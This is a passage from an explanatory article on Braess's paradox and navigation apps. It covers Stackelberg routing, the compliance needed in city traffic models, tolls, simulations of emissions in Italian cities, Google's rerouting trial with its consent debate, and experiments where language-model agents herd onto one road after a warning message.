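| nothing | 64.7 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| private advice only | 64.7 | 65 | 64.8 |

A driver sent to an old route now has a reason to obey, because switching to the shortcut would add about 10 seconds to the trip on average. There is a 7/15 chance that the shortcut is clear, in which case switching would save 22.5 minutes, and an 8/15 chance that it is flooded, in which case switching would add 20 minutes.

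This works only if the flooding is frequent or severe. The shortcut must flood on about half of all days if the delay is 45 minutes, but about 21% of days is enough if the delay is 100 minutes. If the shortcut is nearly always clear, the situation is again the one the theorem describes.

Drivers might respond to the same advice in a different, worse way that is also an equilibrium. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026) prove in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* that, in congestion games, a recommender can largely avoid this problem by designing private advice so that every equilibrium has an average travel time close to the intended one.

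It is harder to stop drivers from discovering what the recommender knows. In the flooding example, the narrow road from Start to A takes 22.5 minutes on clear days and 20 on flooded days, so an observant driver who took 22.5 minutes to reach A could work out that the shortcut was clear and turn onto it. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulated a two-period version of their model and found that private advice became less effective when drivers learned from the road they had used or from the traffic on it. In some cases, the recommender did best by promising full disclosure in the second period, so that drivers had no reason to try the risky road just to learn about it.

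## How many followers must accept a slower route to undo the paradox?

On the 4,000-driver Braess network, 75% of drivers must stay off the shortcut to bring the average journey back to 65 minutes, and 87.5% must do so to reach the system optimum. Half of the possible saving is achieved when about a quarter of drivers stay off it.

Suppose one recommender serves all 4,000 drivers and asks some of them to take the old routes. If a share c comply and split evenly between those routes, while everyone else takes the shortcut, the shortcut share is p = 1 − c and the average journey takes 80 − 35c + 20c² minutes.

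| Compliant share (c) | Compliers' minutes | Other drivers' minutes | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 | 80 |
| 2% | 84.6 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| 10% | 83 | 76 | 76.7 |
| 25% | 80 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| 75% | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 87.5% | 67.5 | 45 | 64.7 |

The first driver to accept the slower route loses 5 minutes but saves the others 40 minutes in total. If 2% of drivers do so, the average journey is 42 seconds shorter, and if 10% do, it is 3.3 minutes shorter. Each additional driver then shortens the average by less.

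When compliance is below 25%, compliers' journeys take longer than the 80 minutes they took before the scheme, but above 25% everyone's journey is shorter, including theirs. At any level of compliance, though, a driver advised to avoid the shortcut would save time by taking it.

### Stackelberg routing

Traffic theorists call this kind of scheme Stackelberg routing. A leader assigns a share c of the traffic to routes it chooses, and the remaining drivers then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium given that assignment. The leader has to anticipate their response, because selfish drivers may fill any road space that compliant drivers leave.

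A good strategy on parallel roads is "largest latency first". The leader works out the system optimum and first fills the roads that are slowest at that optimum, since selfish drivers will take the quick ones anyway. On Pigou's two roads, the leader puts compliers on the wide road. If a quarter of drivers comply, their journeys still take 60 minutes, while everyone else's fall from 60 to 45. If half comply, traffic reaches the optimum.

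Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, describe two guarantees that Roughgarden proved for this strategy on parallel roads:

- Whatever the delay functions, the average journey takes at most 1/c times as long as at the optimum.
- With linear delays, it takes at most 4/(3 + c) times as long.

The first guarantee is more striking because the loss has no upper limit when nobody complies and delays can be arbitrarily steep. If a leader controls 10% of traffic, the average delay is at most ten times the optimum. With linear delays, the limit falls from 1.33 times the optimum with no compliance to 1.29 when the leader controls 10% of traffic and 1.14 at 50%. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* extends the first kind of guarantee to series-parallel networks, where the limit is 1 + 1/c.

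Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no such guarantee holds for networks in general. For any compliant share below 100%, they built a network on which every possible strategy performs as badly as one likes. When half of the traffic complies, it works roughly as follows:

1. A long route runs through k narrow roads, which cause no delay as long as they carry only a quarter of the traffic. At a good split, a quarter takes this route.
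2. The other three-quarters form k small groups. Each group has its own road, which always takes 1 unit of time, so the average journey takes 0.75 units.
3. Each group can also divert along one of the narrow roads. Selfish drivers do this until the narrow road takes 1 unit as well.
4. To prevent these diversions, the leader would need to control three-quarters of the traffic, but it controls only half. Drivers on the long route therefore lose at least about k/3 units.

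With 120 narrow roads, the average journey takes at least about 10 units instead of 0.75. Bonifaci and colleagues add that the leader could not protect even its own followers, so a navigation provider that cared only about its customers would face the same problem.

This failure depends on roads that jam abruptly. With linear delays, the average is bounded relative to the optimum on every network, even if the leader just spreads its drivers in the same proportions as the optimum. If s is the square root of 1 − c, the average is at most (1 + s)²/(1 + 2s) times the optimum, which is 1.21 when half of drivers comply and 1.125 when three-quarters do. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) adapts this strategy to roads that autonomous and human-driven cars share, and gives a bound for linear delays there too.

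### When a few compliers make no difference

Any compliance helps on the 4,000-driver network because the remaining drivers are already on the shortcut and don't change routes in response. In other cases, a small group achieves nothing. Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, studied the smallest share of traffic a leader must control to improve on the equilibrium.

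With 6,000 drivers on the Braess network, that share is 25%. At equilibrium, 3,000 drivers take the shortcut, 1,500 take each old route, and every journey takes 90 minutes. If the leader controls 1,500 drivers or fewer, then wherever it sends them, the other drivers can change routes so that every journey takes 90 minutes again.

Suppose the leader instead controls 1,800 drivers. Splitting them evenly between the old routes would still achieve nothing, because each route would get only 900. But if all 1,800 take Start–A–End, the selfish drivers cannot restore the old pattern. Of the 4,200 selfish drivers, 2,700 take the shortcut and 1,500 take the other old route. Their journeys fall to 87 minutes, while the compliers' journeys still take 90, as before. Reaching the optimum of 75 minutes would require all 6,000 drivers to comply, since anyone free to choose would take the shortcut.

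### When unselfish drivers make traffic worse

In a simpler scheme with no leader, each compliant car would choose the route that adds least to total travel time, counting both its own journey and the delay it causes others. On the 4,000-driver network, these cars would behave just like the compliers in the table, leaving the shortcut until only 12.5% of drivers remained on it.

On other networks, this rule can backfire. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give an example that becomes the following if we express it in minutes. Two thousand drivers have three parallel roads:

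- The first always takes 60 minutes.
- The second takes 30 minutes for every thousand drivers on it.
- The third always takes 30 minutes, but half of the drivers are not allowed to use it.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take the second road, the others take the third, and every journey takes 30 minutes. If the restricted drivers become unselfish, they may move to the 60-minute road, because each of them adds a total of 30 minutes to other drivers' journeys on the second road. The selfish drivers then switch from the third road to the second, which still takes 30 minutes. No journey gets shorter, and the average rises to 45 minutes.

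*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that on series-parallel networks with linear delays, partial altruism can multiply the average travel time by up to 1.5, and that the potential harm is greatest when exactly half of drivers are unselfish. If delays rise with the fourth power of traffic, as they do in many traffic models, the limit is 3 instead of 1.5.

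Hill and Brown also found that more altruism never increases average travel time on a series-parallel network if all drivers may use every road and combine roads into any connected route. If some turns are forbidden, a series-parallel network can behave like Braess's network. In another of their examples, making half of the drivers unselfish raises total travel time from 4 to 5. A planner that anticipates how the selfish drivers will respond can avoid such increases, because it can always send its cars where they would have gone anyway.

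### Compliance in models of real cities

In models of real road networks, a far smaller share of drivers has to comply than in the 4,000-driver example. In *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017) calculated the smallest compliant share needed to reach the system optimum in six standard traffic models. Selfish drivers take the quickest route available, so they fit into the optimum only if it also uses that route. The method calculates how much traffic can travel on such routes, and the rest has to comply.

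| Model | Compliant share needed | Total travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 13% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 20% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 20% | 1.8% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 27% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 50% | 3.4% |
| Chicago region | 53% | 5.1% |

The same method gives 87.5% for the 4,000-driver network. Only the shortcut is quickest at the optimum, and it carries one driver in eight, so the other seven must accept a slower route. In a real city, many people's quickest route is also the one a planner would choose. Sharon and colleagues suggest that larger networks need more compliance because the optimum spreads traffic over more routes, while the number of those routes that also suit selfish drivers grows more slowly.

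These shares apply to a planner who can choose which drivers comply. If 13% of drivers in Sioux Falls signed up at random, too few of them would be making the trips where compliance matters. The time saved is also modest, at 5% or less.

Alternatively, every driver could be slightly unselfish. In models of the morning rush hour in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto, based on mobile phone records from before 2016, each driver minimises their own travel time plus λ times the delay they cause others, so λ = 0 is selfish and λ = 1 gives the optimum. Selfish routing accounts for 15% to 30% of the time these cities lose to congestion, and modest values of λ recover much of that share. More drivers gain than lose. But even at λ = 1, the average commuter saves only one to three minutes, less than the normal day-to-day variation.

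Small weights are much less effective on the 4,000-driver network. A driver is indifferent between the shortcut and an old route when 25 − 20p = 20λ(1 + p), which gives these results:

| Weight on others' delay (λ) | Shortcut share (p) | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/8 | 100% | 80 |
| 1/4 | 80% | 73.8 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 67.5 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 64.7 |

A weight below one-eighth has no effect because leaving the shortcut adds at least 5 minutes to a driver's trip. Traffic in the city models probably shifts at lower weights because many drivers have an alternative that is almost as quick.

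### Steering agents that do not know they are complying

The recommender in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* doesn't need agents to accept a slower route willingly, because it exploits the separate travel-time estimates that Q-learning agents keep for each signal. Suppose the signals are colours, and an agent that sees red expects an old route to take 1.6 units of time and the shortcut to take 1.8. Showing it red sends it to the old route. If the trip takes 1.9 units, the agent moves its estimate for that route a tenth of the way towards 1.9, to 1.63. Once repeated trips push this estimate above 1.8, red stops working, and the recommender has to find another colour under which the agent still prefers the old route.

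The number of signals therefore matters. Carissimo and colleagues prove that an extra signal never reduces the set of choices a recommender can trigger. They tested between 3 and 93 signals, with 40 runs of each combination. With three signals, traffic ended up about as good as with no recommender, but settled slightly faster. With 93, traffic came very close to the optimum. The agents also experimented less over time, which probably helped, because an agent that has stopped trying the shortcut cannot correct a mistaken estimate of it.

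This should fail with no-regret learners. On the 4,000-driver network, a driver whom the recommender diverted from the shortcut one day in ten would lose at least half a minute a day on average, and a no-regret learner would eventually stop accepting that loss. More generally, Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved in *Routing Without Regret* that if all drivers learn in this way and delays do not rise too steeply, then on most days nearly all of them have almost nothing to gain by switching.

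Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that the method amounts to confusing the agents and that a recommender could use it for goals other than shorter journeys. They also note that rewards can steer no-regret learners even if signals cannot.

### Why followers might keep complying

A large fleet benefits from keeping some of its own cars off the shortcut, because each car that takes it delays the rest of the fleet. On the 4,000-driver network, a single fleet that makes up a share f of traffic minimises its average journey time by keeping f − 1/8 of all traffic on the old routes, if f is above 1/8. A fleet with half of all cars would keep 37.5% of all traffic off the shortcut. Its average journey time would fall from 80 minutes to 74.4, and everyone else's would fall to 65.

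If n fleets of equal size carry all the traffic, each considers only the delay it causes its own cars, which has the same result as every driver giving others' delay a weight of 1/n. The average trip takes 67.5 minutes with two fleets and 73.8 with four, and with eight or more the paradox returns in full. One dominant navigation company would therefore have more reason to prevent the paradox than many competing ones. However, a navigation company directs customers rather than its own cars, and customers sent on a slower route can switch to another app.

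With a toll on the shortcut, the operator doesn't have to rely on drivers' goodwill to get them to take slower routes. The toll works like a fee for the app. A toll worth 22.5 minutes of drivers' time produces the optimum, while one worth less than 5 minutes has no effect. If the operator shared the revenue equally among all drivers, each driver's travel time plus any toll, minus their share of the revenue, would be equivalent to 64.7 minutes. The operator could instead pay drivers to take the old routes, but it would have to pay 3,500 people rather than charge 500.

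A toll works only on people who respond to it. If employers paid the toll for more than one driver in eight, traffic could not reach the optimum. Brown points out that a common scheme, which charges each driver for the delay they cause others, can make traffic worse when some drivers ignore the charge, just as partial altruism can. Sharon and colleagues note that road pricing also provokes public opposition, and they suggest an opt-in scheme that pays drivers to sign up and then tolls every trip they make. Carissimo and colleagues add that existing road pricing has worked mainly by reducing the number of trips, so its success is weak evidence that tolls move drivers to better routes.

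Drivers could share the burden without payments by taking turns on the shortcut, and everyone would average 64.7 minutes, the same as with randomised private advice. Carissimo and colleagues note that when people play a congestion game repeatedly, selfish behaviour can sustain outcomes better than equilibrium. Here, a driver who took the shortcut out of turn would save 22.5 minutes that day. If the scheme then collapsed and everyone went back to 80-minute journeys, that driver would lose 15.3 minutes a day, more than cancelling the gain after two days.

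With 4,000 drivers, that threat is not credible. One extra car on the shortcut delays each driver on the second narrow road by 0.6 seconds, which nobody would notice. The recommender could detect a cheating driver from their phone's location and withhold their next turn in the rota, but this would not deter drivers who could use the shortcut without permission. Enforcing the rota would require a gate or number-plate cameras, which would make it a permit system rather than advice.

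## What have city simulations and road trials found?

In simulations of three Italian cities, navigation services reduced emissions when few drivers followed them, but in heavy traffic the benefit usually shrank or reversed when many did. In a road trial in ten US cities, Google moved fewer than 2% of trips away from congested roads, and traffic became slightly faster. Neither study tested for Braess's paradox.

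### Leonia and other towns on the detour

In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues report in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* that the congestion kept residents from getting out of their driveways. They describe a similar case in the Italian mountains in October 2024, when travellers who used Google Maps to avoid highway queues got stuck in traffic jams in local villages.

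Leonia shows that shared advice can move enough traffic to overwhelm small streets, and that much of the harm can fall on people who live along the detour. It does not show that the apps slowed drivers down. Drivers were herding if the detour had become slower than the highway. If it was still quicker, they were not herding, because no driver could have gained by ignoring the app, and the loss fell on the town. Leonia would be an example of Braess's paradox only if closing its streets to through traffic would have made the drivers' own journeys quicker. Deciding between these explanations would require journey times on both routes, which the account does not give.

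In September 2026, Google Maps caused similar crowding in Scotland by wrongly showing the A9, a main road, as closed and directing drivers onto a single-track country road. Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that people in three Perthshire villages could not leave home. Better forecasts of how drivers respond to advice would not have helped, because the app was wrong about the road itself. The case still resembles herding, in that a driver who ignored the app and stayed on the A9 would presumably have arrived sooner.

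### How Cornacchia and colleagues varied adoption

Incidents like these do not reveal how the harm changes with the number of followers. Cornacchia and his co-authors studied this in computer models of Florence, Milan and Rome. The figures below come from a later version of their study, *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), except where noted. The method had four steps:

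1. They used GPS records from 2% to 5% of registered vehicles to estimate how many people drive between each pair of one-square-kilometre areas in the morning peak.
2. They requested routes for these trips from real navigation services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, which favour fast, short or fuel-efficient routes.
3. They gave a service's routes to a random share of vehicles, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They ran each case ten times with different random selections.
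4. They fed all the routes into SUMO, a program that simulates individual vehicles, including queues at traffic lights.

The remaining vehicles formed a control group that chose routes independently and imperfectly. For each of these vehicles, the program multiplied the expected travel time on every road by a random number between 1 and 5, then chose the route with the shortest total. Given a choice between a 10-minute road and a 15-minute road, this rule would pick the slower one about 26% of the time. On routes with many roads, the errors partly cancel. The results were similar when the largest multiplier was 3 or 7 instead of 5.

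Raising adoption in this experiment therefore both increases the number of drivers who rely on the same source and reduces the number who make large random errors. Some of the benefit at low adoption probably comes from correcting those errors, so the size of the benefit depends on how badly real drivers choose routes without an app.

### Fewer roads in use

Cornacchia and colleagues define route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses. As adoption grew, route diversity rose by about 1% at most, then fell once adoption passed a threshold of 25% to 50%, depending on the city and the service. Traffic and emissions also shifted towards highways and other major roads, which make up only about 6% of each network.

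| City | Change in route diversity at full adoption | Major roads' share of emissions, no adoption | Major roads' share of emissions, full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | −12% to −14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | −4% to −7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | −10% to −14% | 26% | 34% |

The ranges in the second column cover the different services. Route diversity is a crude measure, because a street with one car counts as much as a street with a thousand. The emissions shares are better evidence that traffic became more concentrated.

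Competition between apps would do little to prevent this. The routes that different services recommended for the same trip overlapped by 76% on average, and the results were similar when drivers used a mixture of services.

### The best adoption share by city and service

In light traffic, wider adoption usually reduced emissions. At full adoption, average emissions per vehicle were 2% to 5% lower in Florence and 7% to 11% lower in Milan than with no adoption. In Rome, three services increased emissions by 1% to 2.4%, and the others reduced them by up to 3.7%.

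In heavy traffic, the best adoption share varied widely:

| City | Service | Best adoption share | Emissions at higher adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | all six | 70–80% | saving shrinks |
| Milan | Google Maps, all three TomTom versions | 100% | – |
| Milan | Bing Maps | 70% | saving shrinks |
| Milan | Mapbox | 60% | saving shrinks |
| Rome | TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | saving shrinks |
| Rome | TomTom Shortest | 60% | saving shrinks |
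| Rome | TomTom Fastest | 40% | up to 0.5% above no adoption |
| Rome | Google Maps | 40% | up to 2.2% above no adoption |
| Rome | Mapbox | 40% | up to 4.6% above no adoption |
| Rome | Bing Maps | 20% | up to 9.1% above no adoption |

The savings at the best share averaged about 27% in Florence, according to the earlier version of the study, but only 3.3% in Rome. In Milan, they were 19% to 22% for Google Maps and TomTom and about 12% for the other two services.

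Cornacchia and colleagues seem to overstate these results when they write that for most services the environmental benefits "vanish" beyond 60% to 80% adoption. In Florence the benefits shrank but did not disappear, and in Milan four of the six services did best when everyone used them. Rome was the only city where high adoption left emissions above their starting level.

The cities differ partly because the services moved traffic onto different kinds of road. In Florence, it went to a moderately busy main road, and emissions fell until that road filled up. In Milan, it went to several major roads with little traffic, and in Rome to a few that were already crowded.

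Even TomTom's fuel-efficient routes produced the same general pattern. A car that uses little fuel when it takes a route alone can use more when many cars take the same route.

### When concentrated traffic is harmful

Concentrating traffic on fewer roads does not always increase emissions. Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ten-by-ten grid of identical two-way roads. When all vehicles shared an origin and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption grew, even though routes became less diverse. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the quickest routes met in the middle of the grid, and emissions fell at first and then levelled off. The harm therefore seems to come from vehicles meeting at shared junctions rather than from traffic using fewer roads.

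In the city simulations, the steps in adoption that reduced route diversity most also saved the least additional CO₂. The two changes were strongly correlated, with coefficients from −0.88 in Milan to −0.96 in Florence. But both changes depend on adoption, so the correlations cannot show that lower diversity caused the smaller savings.

One remedy for giving many drivers the same route is to add randomness to the advice. In simulations, Nanni and Pappalardo's *Navigation services and urban sustainability* (2023) found that a random component in route suggestions may help reduce urban emissions. The randomness is meant to spread drivers out, not to persuade them to give up a much quicker route.

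Such advice can work well only if drivers have other reasonable routes. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) measured this for 56 cities in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*. For each trip, they looked for up to ten routes that took at most 30% longer than the fastest. They multiplied the number of routes by a factor between 0 and 1, which is higher when the routes overlap less. One trip in Mumbai, for example, had six such routes but scored only 2.18 because they overlapped heavily, while a trip of the same length in Tokyo scored 9. The median score was 5.3 in Mumbai, 6.4 in Rome and 8.7 in Tokyo. Rome's low score may help explain why its best savings were so small.

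TomTom travel times suggest that alternatives matter most when congestion is severe. The most congested trips made up 12.5% of all trips at scores near 0, but only 2.2% at scores near 10. This is only an association, and city centres, which have the lowest scores, are likely to be busy for other reasons too.

The same study proposes lower speed limits on highways and ring roads to make other routes more competitive. In most of the cities, halving these limits raised the score most. This resembles the remedy for Braess's paradox, in which slowing traffic on an attractive road shortens everyone's journey. But the score depends only on the road map, so a higher score does not show that real journeys would be quicker.

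### What the simulations leave out

The main limitation of the three-city study is that its route advice does not react to the simulated traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and would keep recommending the same road however crowded it became in the simulation. Real apps would detect the queue and send some drivers elsewhere.

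Cornacchia and colleagues expect that including this feedback would worsen the concentration, so they consider their results a probable underestimate. The direction is less clear, because feedback could spread drivers across more roads, or make them swing between routes if the information arrived late.

Simulations can include feedback at this scale. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a model of the San Francisco Bay Area in which vehicles can change route during a trip as congestion develops. The model takes three minutes to simulate a day of 19 million trips when half the vehicles can reroute. But such a model needs its own routing algorithm, whereas Cornacchia and colleagues used advice from commercial services.

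The simulations use typical traffic, which also excludes accidents and roadworks, so they can't reproduce detours that arise when a highway is unusually congested. Wider adoption moves traffic towards highways in the simulations, while in Leonia the apps moved it off highways and onto small streets. The two findings are compatible, because apps could send drivers along major roads on an ordinary day and away from them when they jam.

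The simulations do not show whether the extra emissions in Rome come from herding or from a bad equilibrium. Finding out would require travel times on the routes that drivers who followed the advice did not take. Herding seems more likely, because the advice does not account for the traffic it creates.

They also warn that followers and other drivers share the same roads, which blurs the difference between the two groups. This matters less for the results above, because those compare whole simulated cities at different levels of adoption.

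### Google's trial in ten US cities

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services choose the best route for each driver separately, because a service can neither make drivers comply nor predict whether they will. Google tested whether some coordination is possible anyway, in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Los Angeles, Salt Lake City and Seattle. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), two Google engineers, describe the trial in *The power of collaboration*, a post about a paper in *Nature Cities*.

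One of Google's collaborators was Alexandre Bayen. Planetizen (2018) reported that he directed a University of California, Berkeley, institute whose researchers had found that apps may help an individual driver but worsen overall congestion.

In each city, Google selected about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. For six months, it alternated daily between its usual routing algorithm (control days) and a version that added a penalty to the selected segments (treatment days). The penalty shifted recommendations towards alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road.

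Suppose a route through a selected segment takes 30 minutes and an alternative takes 30.5. Adding a one-minute penalty to the segment makes the app recommend the alternative. If the only alternative took 35 minutes, the recommendation would not change. The penalty works like a toll in the app's calculation, but drivers pay nothing. The penalty changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed.

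| Roads measured | Median change in speed |
|---|---|
| Selected segments | about +2% |
| All affected segments | about +0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | about +0.5% |

The second row includes both roads that gained traffic and roads that lost it, so the trial did more than move congestion elsewhere. In Atlanta, for example, traffic shifted from a central highway to a larger number of segments, mostly on the edge of the region, each of which gained a smaller amount. Arora and Kreidieh also report that fuel consumption rates on the selected segments fell by 0.5% to 1%.

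The gains for any one driver are tiny. On a 30-minute trip made entirely on affected roads, a 0.35% increase in speed saves about 6 seconds, and a 0.5% increase saves about 9. Roepel (2026) reports in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* that travel times fell by 0.7%. A 2% speed increase should shorten the time on the selected segments by about 2%, so the 0.7% figure presumably covers longer stretches of road.

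Small gains are not surprising for such a weak intervention. Google changed only trips that had a close alternative, and only near about 100 segments per city. By contrast, *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González) modelled rush hour in five cities, where every driver could give some weight to others' delay.

Google estimated the effects with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which produces an estimate for each city and hour but uses information from other cities and hours when data are sparse. Arora and Kreidieh describe the improvements as statistically significant. They say the estimates for all affected segments were "more diffuse but still positive", but the post gives no numerical intervals. The 0.35% figure therefore deserves less confidence than the 2% figure.

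### Why Google changed whole days, not individual trips

An ordinary experiment would have given the new advice to some drivers and the old advice to others on the same day. On congested roads, that comparison can give the wrong answer. Suppose all 4,000 drivers on the Braess network take the shortcut, and an app moves a random 2% of them to the old routes. Those drivers take 84.6 minutes and the rest take 79.2, so the new advice would appear to add 5.4 minutes. But it actually cuts the average journey from 80 minutes to 79.3, because everyone on the narrow roads benefits.

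Comparing whole days, known as a switchback design, avoids this error because it counts the effect on everyone. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) recommends this design for tests on computer networks for similar reasons, but notes two weaknesses. The effects of one period can carry over into the next, and analysts typically treat each period as a single data point, however many users it contains.

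Alternating days for six months gives about 180 data points per city, far fewer than the number of trips. Alternation does balance the days of the week, since a Monday with the new algorithm comes a week before or after a Monday without it. Carry-over from one day to the next is probably modest because most congestion clears overnight. But a driver who discovers a good route on a treatment day might use it again the next day, which would make the measured effect too small.

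A more serious gap is that daily alternation does not test a permanent change. When some drivers leave a congested road, others may take their place, as they do on the Braess network with 6,000 drivers. Drivers who don't know which algorithm is running each day have little chance to respond this way. After months of the new algorithm, they might do so, and the speed gains could shrink.

### Partial adoption, randomisation and Braess's paradox in the trial

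Google's trial changed the advice that Google Maps gave, not the number of people who used it, so it provides no evidence on whether traffic would be better with fewer users. It also did not test randomised choices. The algorithm varied between days, but on a treatment day it applied the same penalties throughout a city instead of drawing a route at random for each driver.

Nor does a gain from moving a few trips reveal what caused the congestion. Moving 2% of drivers off a crowded road reduces the average journey time in all three of these examples:

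| Starting pattern | Average before | Average after | Change for those who move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-road game, everyone on one road | 100 | 96.9 | 78.4 minutes shorter |
| Pigou's roads, everyone on the narrow one | 60 | 58.8 | none |
| Braess network, everyone on the shortcut | 80 | 79.3 | 4.6 minutes longer |

The trips Google rerouted most resemble those on Pigou's roads, because the algorithm chose alternatives with similar travel times. They provide little evidence about the rest of the traffic, because the algorithm did not reroute trips that lacked such an alternative. Testing for Braess's paradox would have required closing or slowing a road for everyone.

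### Objections about consent and other people's streets

Some critics object that Google changed drivers' routes without asking them. One is Smith (2026), whose article on the conservative site RedState is titled *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. According to the article's summary, some drivers went on "slower routes", whereas Arora and Kreidieh describe routes with "similar travel times". Both could be true, because a route that takes 30 seconds longer is slower but still has a similar travel time. The post does not report how much time rerouted drivers lost or gained, a figure that would settle the matter.

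Google's post appeared nearly eight weeks before Smith's article and does not discuss consent. Roepel notes that the trial was a one-off and that users could still choose any route. This partly answers the objection, but many people follow the default because they expect it to be the quickest, and they would not have known that the ranking had changed. On the other hand, the changes were small, and all drivers, including those who did not use the app, stood to gain from faster roads.

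Cornacchia and colleagues take a stricter view, writing that large-scale road experiments "would require explicit driver consent". An opt-in trial would be possible, but if a fifth of users agreed to take part and they drove like everyone else, the algorithm would reroute fewer than 0.4% of trips, making an already small effect much harder to detect.

Drivers' consent would not cover people who live beside the roads that receive the extra traffic. Google reduced the risk of sending highway traffic down residential streets, as happened in Leonia, by choosing alternatives of a similar road type. Arora and Kreidieh also report that peripheral roads kept higher average speeds and lower overall emissions even when they carried more vehicles. But speed measures the benefit to drivers. Residents may care more about noise and safety, and the post reports no results for either.

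Spreading traffic out does not harm every neighbourhood. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that concentrating it exposes people near highways, often on the edges of cities, to more pollution and noise. Google's method would reduce traffic on the selected segments and add some elsewhere. Whether that is fair depends on who lives along each road and how much traffic they already have, which average speeds don't measure.

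## What happens when the followers are language-model agents?

Language-model agents can herd more strongly than people, because copies of one model tend to react to the same message in the same way. In the main experiment, 50 agents crowded onto one of two identical roads after researchers added a warning to a traffic tip, and they were still there after 100 rounds. Groups of people who saw the same warning stayed split almost evenly between the roads. On Braess's network, agents can produce either the paradox or herding, depending on how the prompt presents past results.

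A language-model agent here is a program that describes a situation to a language model in words, asks it to choose, and then acts on the answer.

### Four traffic messages and 50 agents

Ezaki and colleagues used the two-road game, in which everyone takes 60 minutes if traffic splits evenly. Each of the 50 agents was a separate call to the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, with its reasoning mode off, and the agents could not communicate. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road choices and travel times from the last five days, that day's traffic message, and an instruction to think about how other drivers might react to the same information.

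There were four versions of the message, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each:

- no report
- the previous day's travel time on each road
- a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before
- the same tip, plus a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so that road might become congested

| Message | Average minutes | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing road each day |
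|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Travel times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |

If 50 agents tossed fair coins instead, the average would be 60.8 minutes, so every message did worse than chance.

The agents without a report still swung between the roads, because each agent's memory of its last trip had the same effect as an out-of-date traffic report. In the second round of one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. All 29 then moved to the quicker road and only two agents moved the other way, so the next split was 48 to 2. From then on, nearly every agent changed road every round.

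A formula from Ezaki and colleagues separates two sources of delay. Let f be the share of agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before. The average travel time over many rounds is then

60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures a steady lean towards or away from the emptier road, and the second measures how much f varies from day to day. With no report, f averages 0.96, and with the warning it averages 0.04. These leans are in opposite directions, but each adds 34 minutes. With the bare tip, the lean adds only 0.4 minutes and the variation adds about 4.

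### Why the warning backfired

The warning produced the crowd in four steps:

1. Road B was emptier yesterday, so the message recommends it but warns that others will switch to it.
2. Nearly every agent expects B to fill up and therefore takes A.
3. Road A takes about 95 minutes and B about 25. The switch in the forecast has not happened.
4. B is still the emptier road the next day, so the agents receive the same message again.

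The forecast is self-negating, but it is wrong in the same direction every day, so it does not cause swings. The result also fails the deviation test, because any agent on the crowded road could save nearly 69 minutes by switching alone. This makes it herding, even though it comes from agents rejecting the tip rather than following it.

Experience did little to correct the mistake. In similar runs with 20 agents, agents switched roads after only 3% of slow trips. The few that tried the empty road had a quick trip, but nearly always went back to the crowded one the next day. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten 50-agent runs to round 100, none of the runs escaped the congestion.

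Each agent also gave a one-sentence reason for its choice. In the run analysed, 89% of these reasons mentioned other drivers switching to a road or crowding it. This fits the explanation above, but a model's stated reason may not reflect how it made the choice.

Changing the message quickly broke the pattern. In five runs, agents stopped receiving the warning at round 31 and received travel times instead. On the first morning, 96% to 100% of them took the road that had been empty. The average travel time then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes over rounds 36 to 50. When the messages changed from travel times to the warning instead, no agent took the recommended road on the first morning.

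Small changes in wording also mattered. A more forceful warning raised the average to almost 100 minutes, while a version saying that the recommended road "may not stay clear" gave 83. Adding accurate travel times from the previous day to the warning reduced the average from 95 minutes to 86, but adding them to the bare tip raised it from 64 to 80 and made traffic swing.

### Other models and reasoning settings

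Ezaki and colleagues compared the tip and the warning again, using other models and settings. The figures below are averages over five runs, and the last two columns show how many agents took the recommended road.

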